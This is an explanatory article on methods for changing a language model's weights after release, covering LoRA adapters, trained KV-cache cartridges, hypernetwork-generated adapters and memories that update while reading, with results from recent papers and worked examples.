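# Changing a language model's weights after release: methods, and how they differ from fine-tuning before release

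## What does it mean to change a language model's weights after release?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Developers usually stop changing the weights before they release the model for others to use. A post-release update is any change made after that release to the weights or to a smaller set of trained numbers attached to them.

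*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but forms no new ones. The model has only what it learned in training and what is in the current prompt. The remedies researchers propose have little in common. One permanently rewrites a fact for every user, while another adjusts a scratch memory that disappears when the conversation ends. A chatbot that seems to remember its user may not have changed any weights.

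### The numbers inside a model

The weights start out random. Training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and the largest models today have more than a trillion.

When someone uses the model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers, multiplying them by the weights at each layer. The intermediate results are called activations. Changing the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

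The software that runs a language model keeps some activations after the step that produced them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention layer multiplies each token's list *h* by three weight matrices to get a query *q* = *hW*<sub>q</sub>, a key *k* = *hW*<sub>k</sub> and a value *v* = *hW*<sub>v</sub>. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and mixes those tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text goes on, the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache can grow very large, and it holds information from the text the model has just processed, but the software can delete it at the end of a conversation without affecting the next one.

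Training works on the weights themselves, by gradient steps. The training program runs the model on some text and computes a loss, a number that says how badly the model predicted it. It then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started again from the finished weights on a smaller and chosen set of data. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it as a move from Φ₀, the pre-trained weights, to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The trouble they saw was that ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred customers with a copy each would need about 35 terabytes.

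Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns only a compact description of the change. Take one weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns), where the rank *r* is a small number:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before, and training changes only *A* and *B*. A typical attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, *A* and *B* together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, which produced an adapter of 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models fit in about 354 gigabytes because they share one base model, which takes up nearly all of that space.

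An operator can keep the adapter separate from the base weights or merge it by computing *W*₀ + *BA* once and storing the result. A merged adapter adds no delay to the model's answers, and subtracting *BA* restores *W*₀. The update has the same effect on what the model writes whether it is stored inside the model's weights or outside them.

A customer can change a model's behaviour a good deal with a small adapter, even though the stored base model stays the same. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA did as well on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for right answers, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The paper explains this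 with a rough estimate that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield at most about 320,000 bits of right-or-wrong feedback, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has three million parameters in which to store that feedback.

### Train, freeze, test, release

A developer usually starts by pre-training a model on a huge body of text. Post-training then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights using people's ratings of answers. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. The developer then freezes the weights, runs capability and safety tests on that exact version, called the evaluated checkpoint, and releases it. Telling the model during a chat that it did well does not change its weights.

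Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises customers in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that a changed model gets a new ID. Anthropic may still change the request router, the safety classifiers or the logic that picks each next word. These changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under the same ID, even though the weights have not changed.

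*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the largely static state of current models to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older knowledge and skills when a network trains on new material. Another reason to freeze the weights is to limit users' influence over them. As Transformer points out, if every piece of user feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning ones could gradually erode its original training.

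Another argument for freezing a model is that testers can examine a fixed system at length, list its failures and establish its limits before anyone depends on it. *Position* (2026), which favours letting reinforcement-learning systems keep learning in service, presents this argument fairly. It replies that the world changes around a fixed system, which then either degrades or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks freezing has no drawbacks, but it does not show that testers can learn as much about a system that keeps changing. Testers cannot examine even a frozen language model exhaustively, because the range of possible prompts is endless.

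### Four questions that sort the methods

Answering four questions clears up most confusion about updates after release: which numbers change, how long the change lasts, whom it affects, and who starts it.

The numbers that change may be the base model's own weights, an attachment such as a LoRA adapter, or an internal memory, which is a part of the network that the model is designed to rewrite during use. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveys the attachments and internal memories and describes them all with two operations. Acquisition produces a memory object φ from a source such as a document or the latest few tokens. Augmentation brings φ into the model's computation. For LoRA, acquisition is training *A* and *B*, and augmentation is adding *BA* to *W*₀.

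A language model can learn from new text after release without a gradient step. In *Delta N-gram* (2026), the model looks up short runs of tokens in a table T⁰, and a patch Δ, initially empty, stores what a user's text adds. As new text arrives, a small writer network proposes a value for each table row the text touches, and a strength between 0 and 1 that sets how far the row moves towards that value. The model then reads T⁰ + Δ. The writer network and the rest of the model do not change.

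Methods differ more sharply in how long their updates last. A session-bound update disappears when the conversation or document ends, while a persistent update affects later sessions. Huang and colleagues found that memory objects formed while the model is serving nearly always last for one request or one session, whereas those formed before they go into use nearly always persist. The second kind can still be formed long after the base model's release.

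A model's weights can also change while the released file stays the same. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents language models that update their own weights in sequence, and comparing the released files would not reveal these updates.

Who a change affects depends largely on how the operator serves the model. Many users normally share one copy of the weights, so a change to the base model affects all of them. Adapters make narrower changes easier, because one server can hold many adapters and apply a different one to each request in a batch. In *Delta N-gram*, each change applies to a single user, and clearing Δ removes that user's memory. If anyone can download a model's weights, a change affects only those who use the altered copy, and the original remains in circulation.

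Of the four questions, who starts the update is the hardest to answer cleanly, because the party that triggers a change often isn't the one that decided how changes work. Huang and colleagues discuss networks that read a document and generate a LoRA adapter for it in a single pass. A developer trained the network months earlier, but it generates the adapter only when a user supplies the document. A model with an internal memory applies its built-in update rule as text arrives, without anyone deciding to update it at the time.

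The main families answer the four questions as follows.

| Family | Which numbers change | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary new version | The base model's own weights | Until the developer retires the version | Everyone who moves to it | Developer |
| Customer fine-tuning | Usually a LoRA adapter | Until the customer removes it | That customer's users | Customer |
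| Document attachments, such as Cartridges | A small trained attachment | As long as somebody keeps it | Anyone whose request loads it | Developer or customer |
| Generated adapters | An adapter that a second network writes | Usually one request or session | The user who supplied the text | User |
| Memories that update during reading, such as Titans | An internal memory | Until the text or conversation ends | One user | The model's built-in rule |
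| Per-user memory tables, such as *Delta N-gram* | A patch on a table beside the frozen model | Until somebody clears it, or it fades | One user | The built-in rule, on the user's text |
| Knowledge edits | Chosen base weights, or a side memory | Until somebody reverses the edit | Everyone on the edited copy | Whoever holds the weights |
| Training on live use | Base weights or an adapter | Persistent | One user or all, by design | Developer, from users' feedback |
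| Self-directed updates | Base weights or an adapter | Varies with the design | Varies with the design | The model |

The table includes the developer's new version because it is by far the most familiar way for weights to change after a release, and the easiest to classify. The developer trains and tests the model again, then releases it under a new name, so the new version has its own evaluated checkpoint. Customer fine-tuning is also routine. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, lets businesses adapt Gemini models with LoRA. The evaluated base checkpoint stays the same, but the customer's users interact with the base plus an adapter that did not exist when Google ran its tests.

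### Retrieval, saved notes and Multi-Token Attention

Two things resemble the entries in the table but don't belong there. The more common one is memory stored as text. Transformer explains that when Claude recalls something about a returning user, the system has stored information from earlier chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. Web search and document search work similarly, through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The passages change the activations and fill the KV cache but don't change the weights.

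*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) contains a set-up that makes the difference exact. The experimenters take an original model with weights θ₀ and train it on 20 facts, one after another, so that the weights become θ₁, θ₂ and so on. They then ask a question *x* without supplying the fact. Whatever the training achieved must show up through the weights, because there is nowhere else for it to be. For comparison they give the original model the fact *f* and the question together. In symbols, they compare

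π<sub>θᵢ</sub>( · | *x* ) with π<sub>θ₀</sub>( · | *f* ⊕ *x* )

where π is the model's distribution over answers and ⊕ joins two pieces of text. A user may get the same correct answer from both. Take the stored text away, though, and the original model has lost the fact completely, while the trained model still has whatever it learned.

Huang and colleagues recommend storing information as text where a task needs exact quotation, a record of where information came from, deletion of a particular item, or correction by a person. These are easy in a text store and hard once training has compressed the text into parameters. The disadvantage is that the model must process the text again, which takes more computing the longer the text is.

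The other non-case turns on a word. The numbers that say how strongly one token draws on another go by the name of "attention weights", and a paper about changing them can sound like a paper about changing the model's weights. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, is such a paper. In standard attention the weights come from the formula

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)

where *Q* and *K* stack the queries and keys of all the tokens, *d* is the length of each query, and softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one (a mask stops tokens from drawing on later ones). Every entry of *A* depends on the text in front of the model. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) draws the contrast with the filters of an image-recognition network, which apply the same learned coefficients to every input, whereas attention weights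 adapt to each one. In the vocabulary of stored and computed numbers, attention weights are activations.

Golovneva and colleagues address a limitation of the formula, which is that each entry of *A* compares just one query with one key. To find a sentence that mentions both Alice and a rabbit, the model must encode both words in a single query. Their method slides a small grid of learned coefficients, called a convolution kernel, across the table of scores before the softmax, so that a match for "Alice" and a nearby match for "rabbit" can reinforce each other. Other learned coefficients mix the results of neighbouring attention heads, the parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer. On a toy task of finding the block of letters that contains two given letters, a standard transformer failed 51.6% of the time on average, with wide variation between runs, while the new method failed 0.1%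 of the time.

The kernels are weights. Models with 880 million parameters learned them during pre-training on 105 billion tokens, along with their other weights. The kernels add 0.001% to the parameter count and, like the other weights, are fixed once training stops. The method would count as a post-release update only if someone added the kernels to a model already released and trained them there, which the paper does not do.

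*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Golovneva also co-authored, comes closer to the subject. The researchers fine-tune a model on what users wrote in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About a quarter of the users' messages were second attempts that included some feedback on the first answer, and the method turns these into pairs of better and worse replies. The data come from real use, but the researchers train offline on a fixed log and produce a new checkpoint, much as a developer does when preparing an ordinary new version.

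### Is a memory that does not last a change of weights?

Researchers disagree on what to call the internal memories, which take learning steps during use and then lose what they learned. The common names are "test-time training" and "test-time memorisation". Behrouz and colleagues reject both, although some of them also designed Titans, a leading example of such a memory. They define in-context learning as any adaptation to a given context. Ordinary attention adapts without parameters of its own, by looking back at the stored keys and values, while an internal memory compresses the context into parameters. Because that knowledge is lost when the context is removed, they class internal memories as "parametric in-context learning", which is related to prompting.

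By the same definition, *Nested Learning* also counts pre-training as in-context learning, with the whole training corpus as the context. The two are separate in today's models because nothing passes from the fast-changing parts to the slow-changing ones. The paper concludes that there is no clear border between training and use. This broad definition is useful for designing networks whose parts change at many different speeds, which is the paper's purpose. It is less useful for judging whether a product has changed since its safety tests, because a prompt and a year of pre-training both fall under it.

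Huang and colleagues draw the boundary differently, according to whether a separate operation produced the memory object. The ordinary KV cache falls outside because it is only a by-product of reading, while the memory in Titans falls inside, however briefly it lasts. Behrouz and colleagues use persistence as the criterion instead. Linear attention, a variant of the attention mechanism that needs less computation, shows that the mathematics does little to settle where the boundary lies. The layer keeps a matrix and updates it at every token by *W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ. The model multiplies by this matrix just as it multiplies by any weight matrix, yet the matrix contains only a summary of the current text. Some researchers call it a hidden state and others call it "fast weights", and both descriptions are accurate.

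"Continual learning" is used even more loosely. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes it as typically requiring parameters that change over time, but *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the phrase in its subtitle for agents whose weights stay frozen. Even the careful taxonomy by Huang and colleagues classifies sparse memory fine-tuning, which writes new facts into a few selected slots of a memory layer, inconsistently. Their text places it among the methods formed before service, while their comparison table places it among those formed during service. The algorithm fits either description because an operator could run it overnight on a copy or continuously on the live model.

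How long a weight change lasts matters more to what testing can guarantee than how the change is made. A model with a session-bound memory returns to its evaluated checkpoint when the session ends. Its update rule was also part of the system the developer tested, so testers could feed it long or hostile documents and watch what the memory did. They could not do this with an adapter that a customer trains a month after release. Testers still need to check the session-bound model on long documents, because its weights change slightly from the released ones as it reads, and short prompts barely use the memory.

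## How can a document be trained into a small attachment while the model stays frozen?

Suppose a bank's analysts spend a week asking a language model about one 100,000-token annual report. Normally the report goes into the prompt. The operator can save its KV cache for later questions, but the cache takes up a lot of GPU memory whenever the model answers. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces this cache with a much smaller, trained one called a cartridge. The base model stays frozen. The cartridge affects only the requests that load it, and it persists until somebody deletes it.

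### A KV cache made of trained numbers

When a user asks a question with a cartridge loaded, each attention layer computes its output for the *i*-th token of the question as

*y*<sub>i</sub> = [ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*a*<sub>j</sub>/√*d*) *b*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>t</sub>/√*d*) *v*<sub>t</sub> ] / [ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*a*<sub>j</sub>/√*d*) + Σ<sub>t</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>t</sub>/√*d*) ]

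Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the token's query, *d* is the length of a key, and *k*<sub>t</sub> and *v*<sub>t</sub> are the keys and values of the question's tokens up to *i*. The cartridge's trained keys and values are *a*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub>, for *j* from 1 to *p*. If the document were in the prompt instead, the sums over *j* would run over its tokens, perhaps 100,000 of them. The cartridge's designer chooses *p*, typically between a few hundred and a few thousand. The method is a simplified form of prefix tuning, a 2021 technique that puts trained vectors in front of the user's text.

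The memory saving is easy to work out for Llama-3-8B. The model has 32 layers, and each layer stores keys and values for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits a number takes 2 bytes, so one token needs

32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

A text of 131,072 tokens, about the most that the version in the experiments accepts, therefore needs 16 GiB. A cartridge with *p* = 2,048 needs 256 MiB, or one sixty-fourth as much. On an 80 GB GPU the model's weights take about 16 GB, and the rest has room for three full caches or more than two hundred cartridges. (The paper's own example, 84 GB for 128,000 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, is about twice what the same sum gives for that model's 80 layers.)

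### Self-Study

A cartridge can be trained on the document itself with the ordinary next-token loss. When Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with financial reports, the model could recite the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it did badly on other kinds of question about the same report.

Their solution, Self-Study, trains on conversations about the document instead. Software produces each conversation in four steps:

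1. It cuts a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document.
2. It picks one of five kinds of general instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a restructuring of the information, a practical use or something creative.
3. One copy of the model reads the chunk and the instruction and writes a user's message.
4. Another copy reads the chunk and the message, but not the instruction, and writes the reply.

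This takes many conversations. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, followed the method with about 130,000 question-and-answer pairs for each document of roughly 100,000 tokens.

The training itself uses context distillation, which teaches a model to behave without a text as it would with the text in view. The same frozen model plays two parts. As the "teacher" it has the chunk in its prompt, and as the "student" it has only the cartridge. Training looks for the cartridge *Z* that minimises

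Σ<sub>(x, c)</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( *F*( · | *c* ⊕ *x*<sub>1:i−1</sub> ) ‖ *F*<sub>Z</sub>( · | *x*<sub>1:i−1</sub> ) )

In this expression *x* is a conversation, *c* is the chunk it came from, *x*<sub>1:i−1</sub> is the part of the conversation before token *i*, and ⊕ joins two texts. *F* gives the frozen model's probabilities for the next token, and *F*<sub>Z</sub> gives the same model's probabilities with the cartridge loaded. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart the two are:

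D<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>w</sub> *P*(*w*) log( *P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*) )

where *w* runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. Gradient steps pass back through the frozen model and change only the keys and values in *Z*.

With an ordinary next-token loss, the student learns which token came next. With the divergence used in distillation, it also learns which other tokens were reasonable, and how reasonable. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same conversations. One test, MTOB, involves using a grammar book to translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material. Distillation scored more than eight points higher there on chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions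 about fictional patient records, it scored 3.7 percentage points higher. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one added 7.9 points on MTOB and about five on LongHealth, but nothing on QASPER, which has mostly factual questions about research papers.

The starting values matter even more. Cartridges that started as random numbers scored 29.9% on LongHealth, while those that started as the cache of the document's first *p* tokens scored 55.3%. Most of that gain doesn't depend on using the document's own text, since starting from the cache of an unrelated Wikipedia page gave 51.3%.

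### How well cartridges replace the text

Across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of putting the text in the prompt with 38.6 times less memory on average. At that size, a GPU serving many users produced 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving varied widely, from at most about tenfold on LongHealth to a hundredfold on QASPER. The existing compression methods in the comparison lost quality even at twofold compression.

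Because Self-Study works on one chunk at a time, the document can be longer than the model's context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues made a cartridge from a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook for a model that accepts 128,000 tokens. With the cartridge, the model scored 11.0 chrF points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. The cartridge only matched a prompt containing a 60,000-token selection that the benchmark's makers had put together by hand. A prompt can therefore work as well for someone who knows which pages matter, but it uses more memory.

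Training a cartridge for the eight-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs with unoptimised code, or four GPU-hours per document. That is far more compute than the model needs to read the document once, so training is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about a text that seldom changes. A later benchmark covers information that keeps changing.

How far a document can be compressed depends on what is in it. In *Cartridges at Scale*, a study from Amazon, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge per document at several sizes. For patient records, accuracy fell from 81.1% at twofold compression to 77.3% at a hundredfold, compared with 87.4% when the model was given the text itself. For company earnings reports, where the questions need exact figures from tables, it fell from 62.7% to 23.0% over the same range. They also found that the original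 Self-Study procedure produced questions about the prose of financial reports and neglected the numbers in the tables. A cartridge can hardly store a figure that appears in none of its training conversations. Having a larger model write the questions, twenty at a time, improved coverage.

### Side effects on unrelated questions

A cartridge can also be a LoRA adapter instead of a KV cache, trained on the same conversations with the same loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two at equal memory. The cache did better on questions about the documents, with a best LongHealth score of 55.6% against 47.25% for LoRA. They also tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that is unrelated to the documents. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, but only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cache grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB.

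These results are good evidence that very large LoRA adapters are a bad place to store a document. The largest had rank 1,632, far above normal ranks, and the two methods scored about the same at the smallest size. The results are only weak evidence that cartridges are harmless, because they compare larger cartridges with smaller ones rather than with the model alone. The paper's appendix gives 60.0% as the starting point of LoRA's decline, and describes the cartridges' scores of 54.7% and 54.3% as a degradation that barely depends on size. If 60.0% is roughly the unaided model's score, even the smallest cartridge lowered the score by more than five points.

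Eyuboglu and colleagues could not explain why the cache holds up better than a LoRA adapter. One plausible reason is that an adapter changes the result of a matrix multiplication for every token, whereas attention can give a cached position almost no weight if its key does not match the query. Laguna and colleagues doubted that this protection survives training. They loaded cartridges for patient records, research papers and the Kalamang book into small Qwen and Gemma models, then tested the models on 1,500 general-knowledge questions and 541 prompts with checkable instructions, all unrelated to the loaded text.

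The cartridges reduced accuracy and instruction-following more than putting the full document in the prompt did. Simpler methods, which shrink a cache by discarding entries, disturbed the model less but lost more of the document. In one failure, a model with the patient records loaded gave a wrong date of birth for the Dalai Lama and attributed it to a sentence that does not exist in the records. Another response, a biography of "John Doe", said he had pancreatic cancer but still passed the automatic check, which covered only commas, highlighting and the opening name.

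Models with cartridges also rarely declined to answer when they lacked the information. When Laguna and colleagues asked about a document other than the one loaded, models with cartridges declined at most 10% of the time, compared with 36% to 98% for models with the full text, no text or a cache with entries removed.

The training objective explains much of this. Every conversation in Self-Study concerns the document, so the loss does not penalise changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Longer training does not help, and telling the model to ignore the document when it is irrelevant does not reliably help either. One remedy that worked was to mix general-purpose prompts into the training data, using the model's answers *without* the document as the target. Even 1% of such data made a clear difference, and 5% removed much of the harm with little or no loss of performance on questions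 about the document. Another was to leave the cartridge unchanged and add a filter that compares each question with the ten most similar ones from Self-Study, loading the cartridge only if they are close enough. The filter chose correctly for over 90% of relevant questions and over 90% of irrelevant ones.

These results are more informative than the original MMLU comparison, and they suggest that a cartridge is not a neutral copy of its document. They cover knowledge, instruction-following and contamination by the document, but not responses to harmful requests, which a cartridge might also alter. Any damage ends when the operator unloads the cartridge.

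### Loading several cartridges at once

KV caches can be concatenated, so one could train a cartridge for each document and load whichever ones a question needs. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this with the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing. They trained the four cartridges separately, loaded them in pairs and asked questions that needed both reports. The model predicted the reference answers better with a pair of cartridges than with a single cartridge or with both reports in the prompt. The prompt was a weak baseline, because two reports of about 100,000 tokens each do not fit in a 128,000-token window, so the researchers had to truncate them.

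Cartridges interfere badly with one another when many are loaded at once. Hardalov and colleagues trained one for each of 20 patients in LongHealth. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded. That is worse than the 37.5% it scored with no records, and close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Hardalov and colleagues say that the original work never tested combinations, but it did include an experiment with pairs. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) presents the two findings side by side, and they are compatible because two cartridges can work together even if 20 do not.

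The interference largely disappears if the cartridges are sometimes loaded together during training. In a quarter of the training examples, Hardalov and colleagues loaded the relevant cartridge with a random selection of others, so that the loss rewarded picking out the right one. Accuracy with all 20 then rose to 77.8%, and the order of the cartridges made no difference. Separate cartridges lose some of their convenience, however, because their training now depends on which others they are likely to be loaded with.

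### A second network that writes the adapter

Half an hour is too long for someone who uploads a file and wants an answer. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) does the slow part in advance by training a hypernetwork, a network that generates a LoRA adapter from a document.

The frozen base model first reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the activations from every layer. However long the text, it condenses each layer's activations into eight vectors, and turns each vector into one row of *A* and one column of *B*, the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. The result is a rank-8 adapter. For a longer document the software splits the text into *K* chunks and stacks their adapters into one of rank 8*K*, so capacity grows with length. The training objective is

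min<sub>φ</sub> E<sub>(c, x, y)</sub> D<sub>KL</sub>( *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>θ + H<sub>φ</sub>(c)</sub>(*y* | *x*) )

where *c* is a document, *x* a question about it, *y* an answer, *p* the model's distribution over answers, θ the frozen weights and *H*<sub>φ</sub>(*c*) the adapter that the hypernetwork writes. E stands for the average over the training data. This is context distillation again, but with a different thing to adjust. Self-Study solves the problem afresh for each document by changing *Z*. Here training changes φ, the hypernetwork's own weights, over about 3.2 million texts, and a new document then needs no gradient steps at all.

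With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork produced an adapter in under a second. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On a sample of 100 passages, the hypernetwork scored 86.6% on the same relative scale, while distilling each passage separately with 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes and reached 65.0%. The comparison favors the hypernetwork because 100 questions is few for distillation; Self-Study uses tens of thousands, though for much longer texts. Charakorn and colleagues expect that separate distillation would come out ahead with hundreds or thousands of questions. Results on longer documents were mixed, with 85.7% on one benchmark but only 48.1% and 53.4% on two others.

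*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Tencent, tested three such generators, Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and its own CLIK, on the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same training data. Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter separately, while CLIK generates all the layers' adapters together so that they can depend on one another. The scores below are F1, which rewards an answer for containing the right words and penalises extra ones. The prompts asked for short answers. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage.

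| What the model had | SQuAD | ROPES | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text in its prompt | 71.1 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| A CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 |
| A SHINE adapter | 35.2 | 34.4 | 22.2 |
| A Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Nothing | 15.1 | 35.6 | 20.7 |

All three generators score far below giving the model the text on HotpotQA, and Doc-to-LoRA does worse there and on ROPES than no adapter at all. This is partly because Doc-to-LoRA's answers are wordy. On SQuAD they contained 79.1% of the reference words, close to CLIK's 81.7%, but so many other words that precision was 20.2%. None of the generators had seen the instruction to answer briefly in training, so the table understates what the adapters store, though it fairly reflects what a user would get.

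Generators also need a lot of training before they can process documents quickly. CLIK's training took 39,100 GPU-hours, enough to train nearly 10,000 cartridges at four GPU-hours each. The models and hardware differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that generators suit services that handle a large and unpredictable stream of documents, while cartridges suit a few important ones.

Until recently these generators worked only with small models. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained one mostly on five models of one to three billion parameters, then fitted it to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek v4 Flash in about three days on 64 GPUs. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the large model correctly predicted 84.9% of tokens with an adapter and 63.4% without one, given the true text up to each point. At 8,192 tokens, twice the longest text in training, nearly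 all of this advantage disappeared, and at 16,384 the model did much worse with the adapter than without it. The test measures verbatim recall, which the failed next-token cartridges were also good at. The result shows that the method can be applied to large models, but its usefulness in them remains undemonstrated until someone tests question answering, which Devine and colleagues leave for later work.

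Like cartridges, generated adapters do poorly on questions unrelated to the document. When Charakorn and colleagues gave Doc-to-LoRA a book chapter instead of the relevant SQuAD passage, the model scored 0.126 with the resulting adapter, compared with 0.175 with the chapter in its prompt. When they replaced the passage with the single sentence "You are a useful assistant", the adapter lowered the score from 0.201 to 0.096. Separate distillation with ten questions did not cause such a drop, so the problem seems to come from what the hypernetwork learned. The researchers suspect that it learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was. They propose adding irrelevant questions to the training data, much as Laguna and colleagues later did for cartridges.

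Slow training and a single pass can each produce either a KV cache or a LoRA adapter. Charakorn and colleagues also had their hypernetwork generate a KV cache of 20 positions, which let a model retrieve a hidden number almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens. *Still* (2026) likewise compacts a KV cache in one pass. Charakorn and colleagues say such a cache does not put information into the model's weights, though Huang and colleagues count prefix tuning as memory held in parameters.

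Newer work extends the generators beyond single documents. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the hypernetwork's internal codes and decodes the result into one adapter. The source text can also be an instruction instead of a set of facts. Charakorn and colleagues name safety prompts as good candidates for distillation, since they otherwise take up part of every conversation. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork turns a supervisor's verbal feedback into repeated weight updates for an agent while the agent is in use.

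## How do models whose weights change while they read work?

A transformer needs more computation for each new token as a text gets longer, because attention compares the token with every earlier one. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* estimates that the ten-millionth token takes a million times longer to process than the tenth. A cartridge avoids this by compressing a document before anyone asks about it. Other models compress text as they read it, by training some of their own weights on it. The number of these weights stays the same however long the text is, so each token takes about the same amount of computation.

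### An outer loop and an inner loop

These models learn in two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which ends before release. It sets the ordinary weights and everything that governs later learning: the layers that turn a token into a key and a value, usually the memory's starting state, and often small layers that set the size of each learning step. The inner loop runs whenever the model reads, and it changes only the memory.

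The outer loop prepares the model for the inner one. At each outer step, the training program runs the model through a text, updating the memory along the way, and measures how well the model predicts the text. It then traces the error back through the memory updates and adjusts the outer weights so that similar updates will work better next time. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

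Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) physically separate the two loops in *Federated Nested Learning*. Each user's device trains a small adapter on top of a frozen language model, and a server averages the adapters from many devices. These adapters determine what the model writes into its memory and how it reads that memory back. The memory starts at zero for every text and never leaves the device.

Researchers often call the inner numbers "fast weights" and the outer ones "slow weights". *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992.

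### The delta rule

The simplest memory is a matrix *M* that should return a value *v* when the model multiplies it by a key *k*. Half the squared error measures how far off it is:

ℓ(*M*) = ½‖*Mk* − *v*‖²

The gradient of this error with respect to *M* is (*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ. A step of size η in the opposite direction gives the delta rule:

*M*′ = *M* − η(*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ = *M* + η(*v* − *Mk*)*k*ᵀ

The bracketed term *v* − *Mk* is the difference between what the memory should return and what it does return. Multiplying by *k*ᵀ stores the correction so that a later reading with *k* includes it.

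Suppose the memory *M* starts at zero, *k* = (1, 0), *v* = (2, 1) and η = 0.5. After the first step, *M* has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so reading *k* returns (1, 0.5), halfway to *v*. A second step on the same pair halves the remaining error: the rows become (1.5, 0) and (0.75, 0), and reading *k* returns (1.5, 0.75).

Linear attention adds *vk*ᵀ at each write without subtracting what the memory already returns. With the same step size, it would reach (2, 1) after two writes and overshoot to (3, 1.5) after three. The delta rule would reach (1.75, 0.875) after three writes and keep approaching the target.

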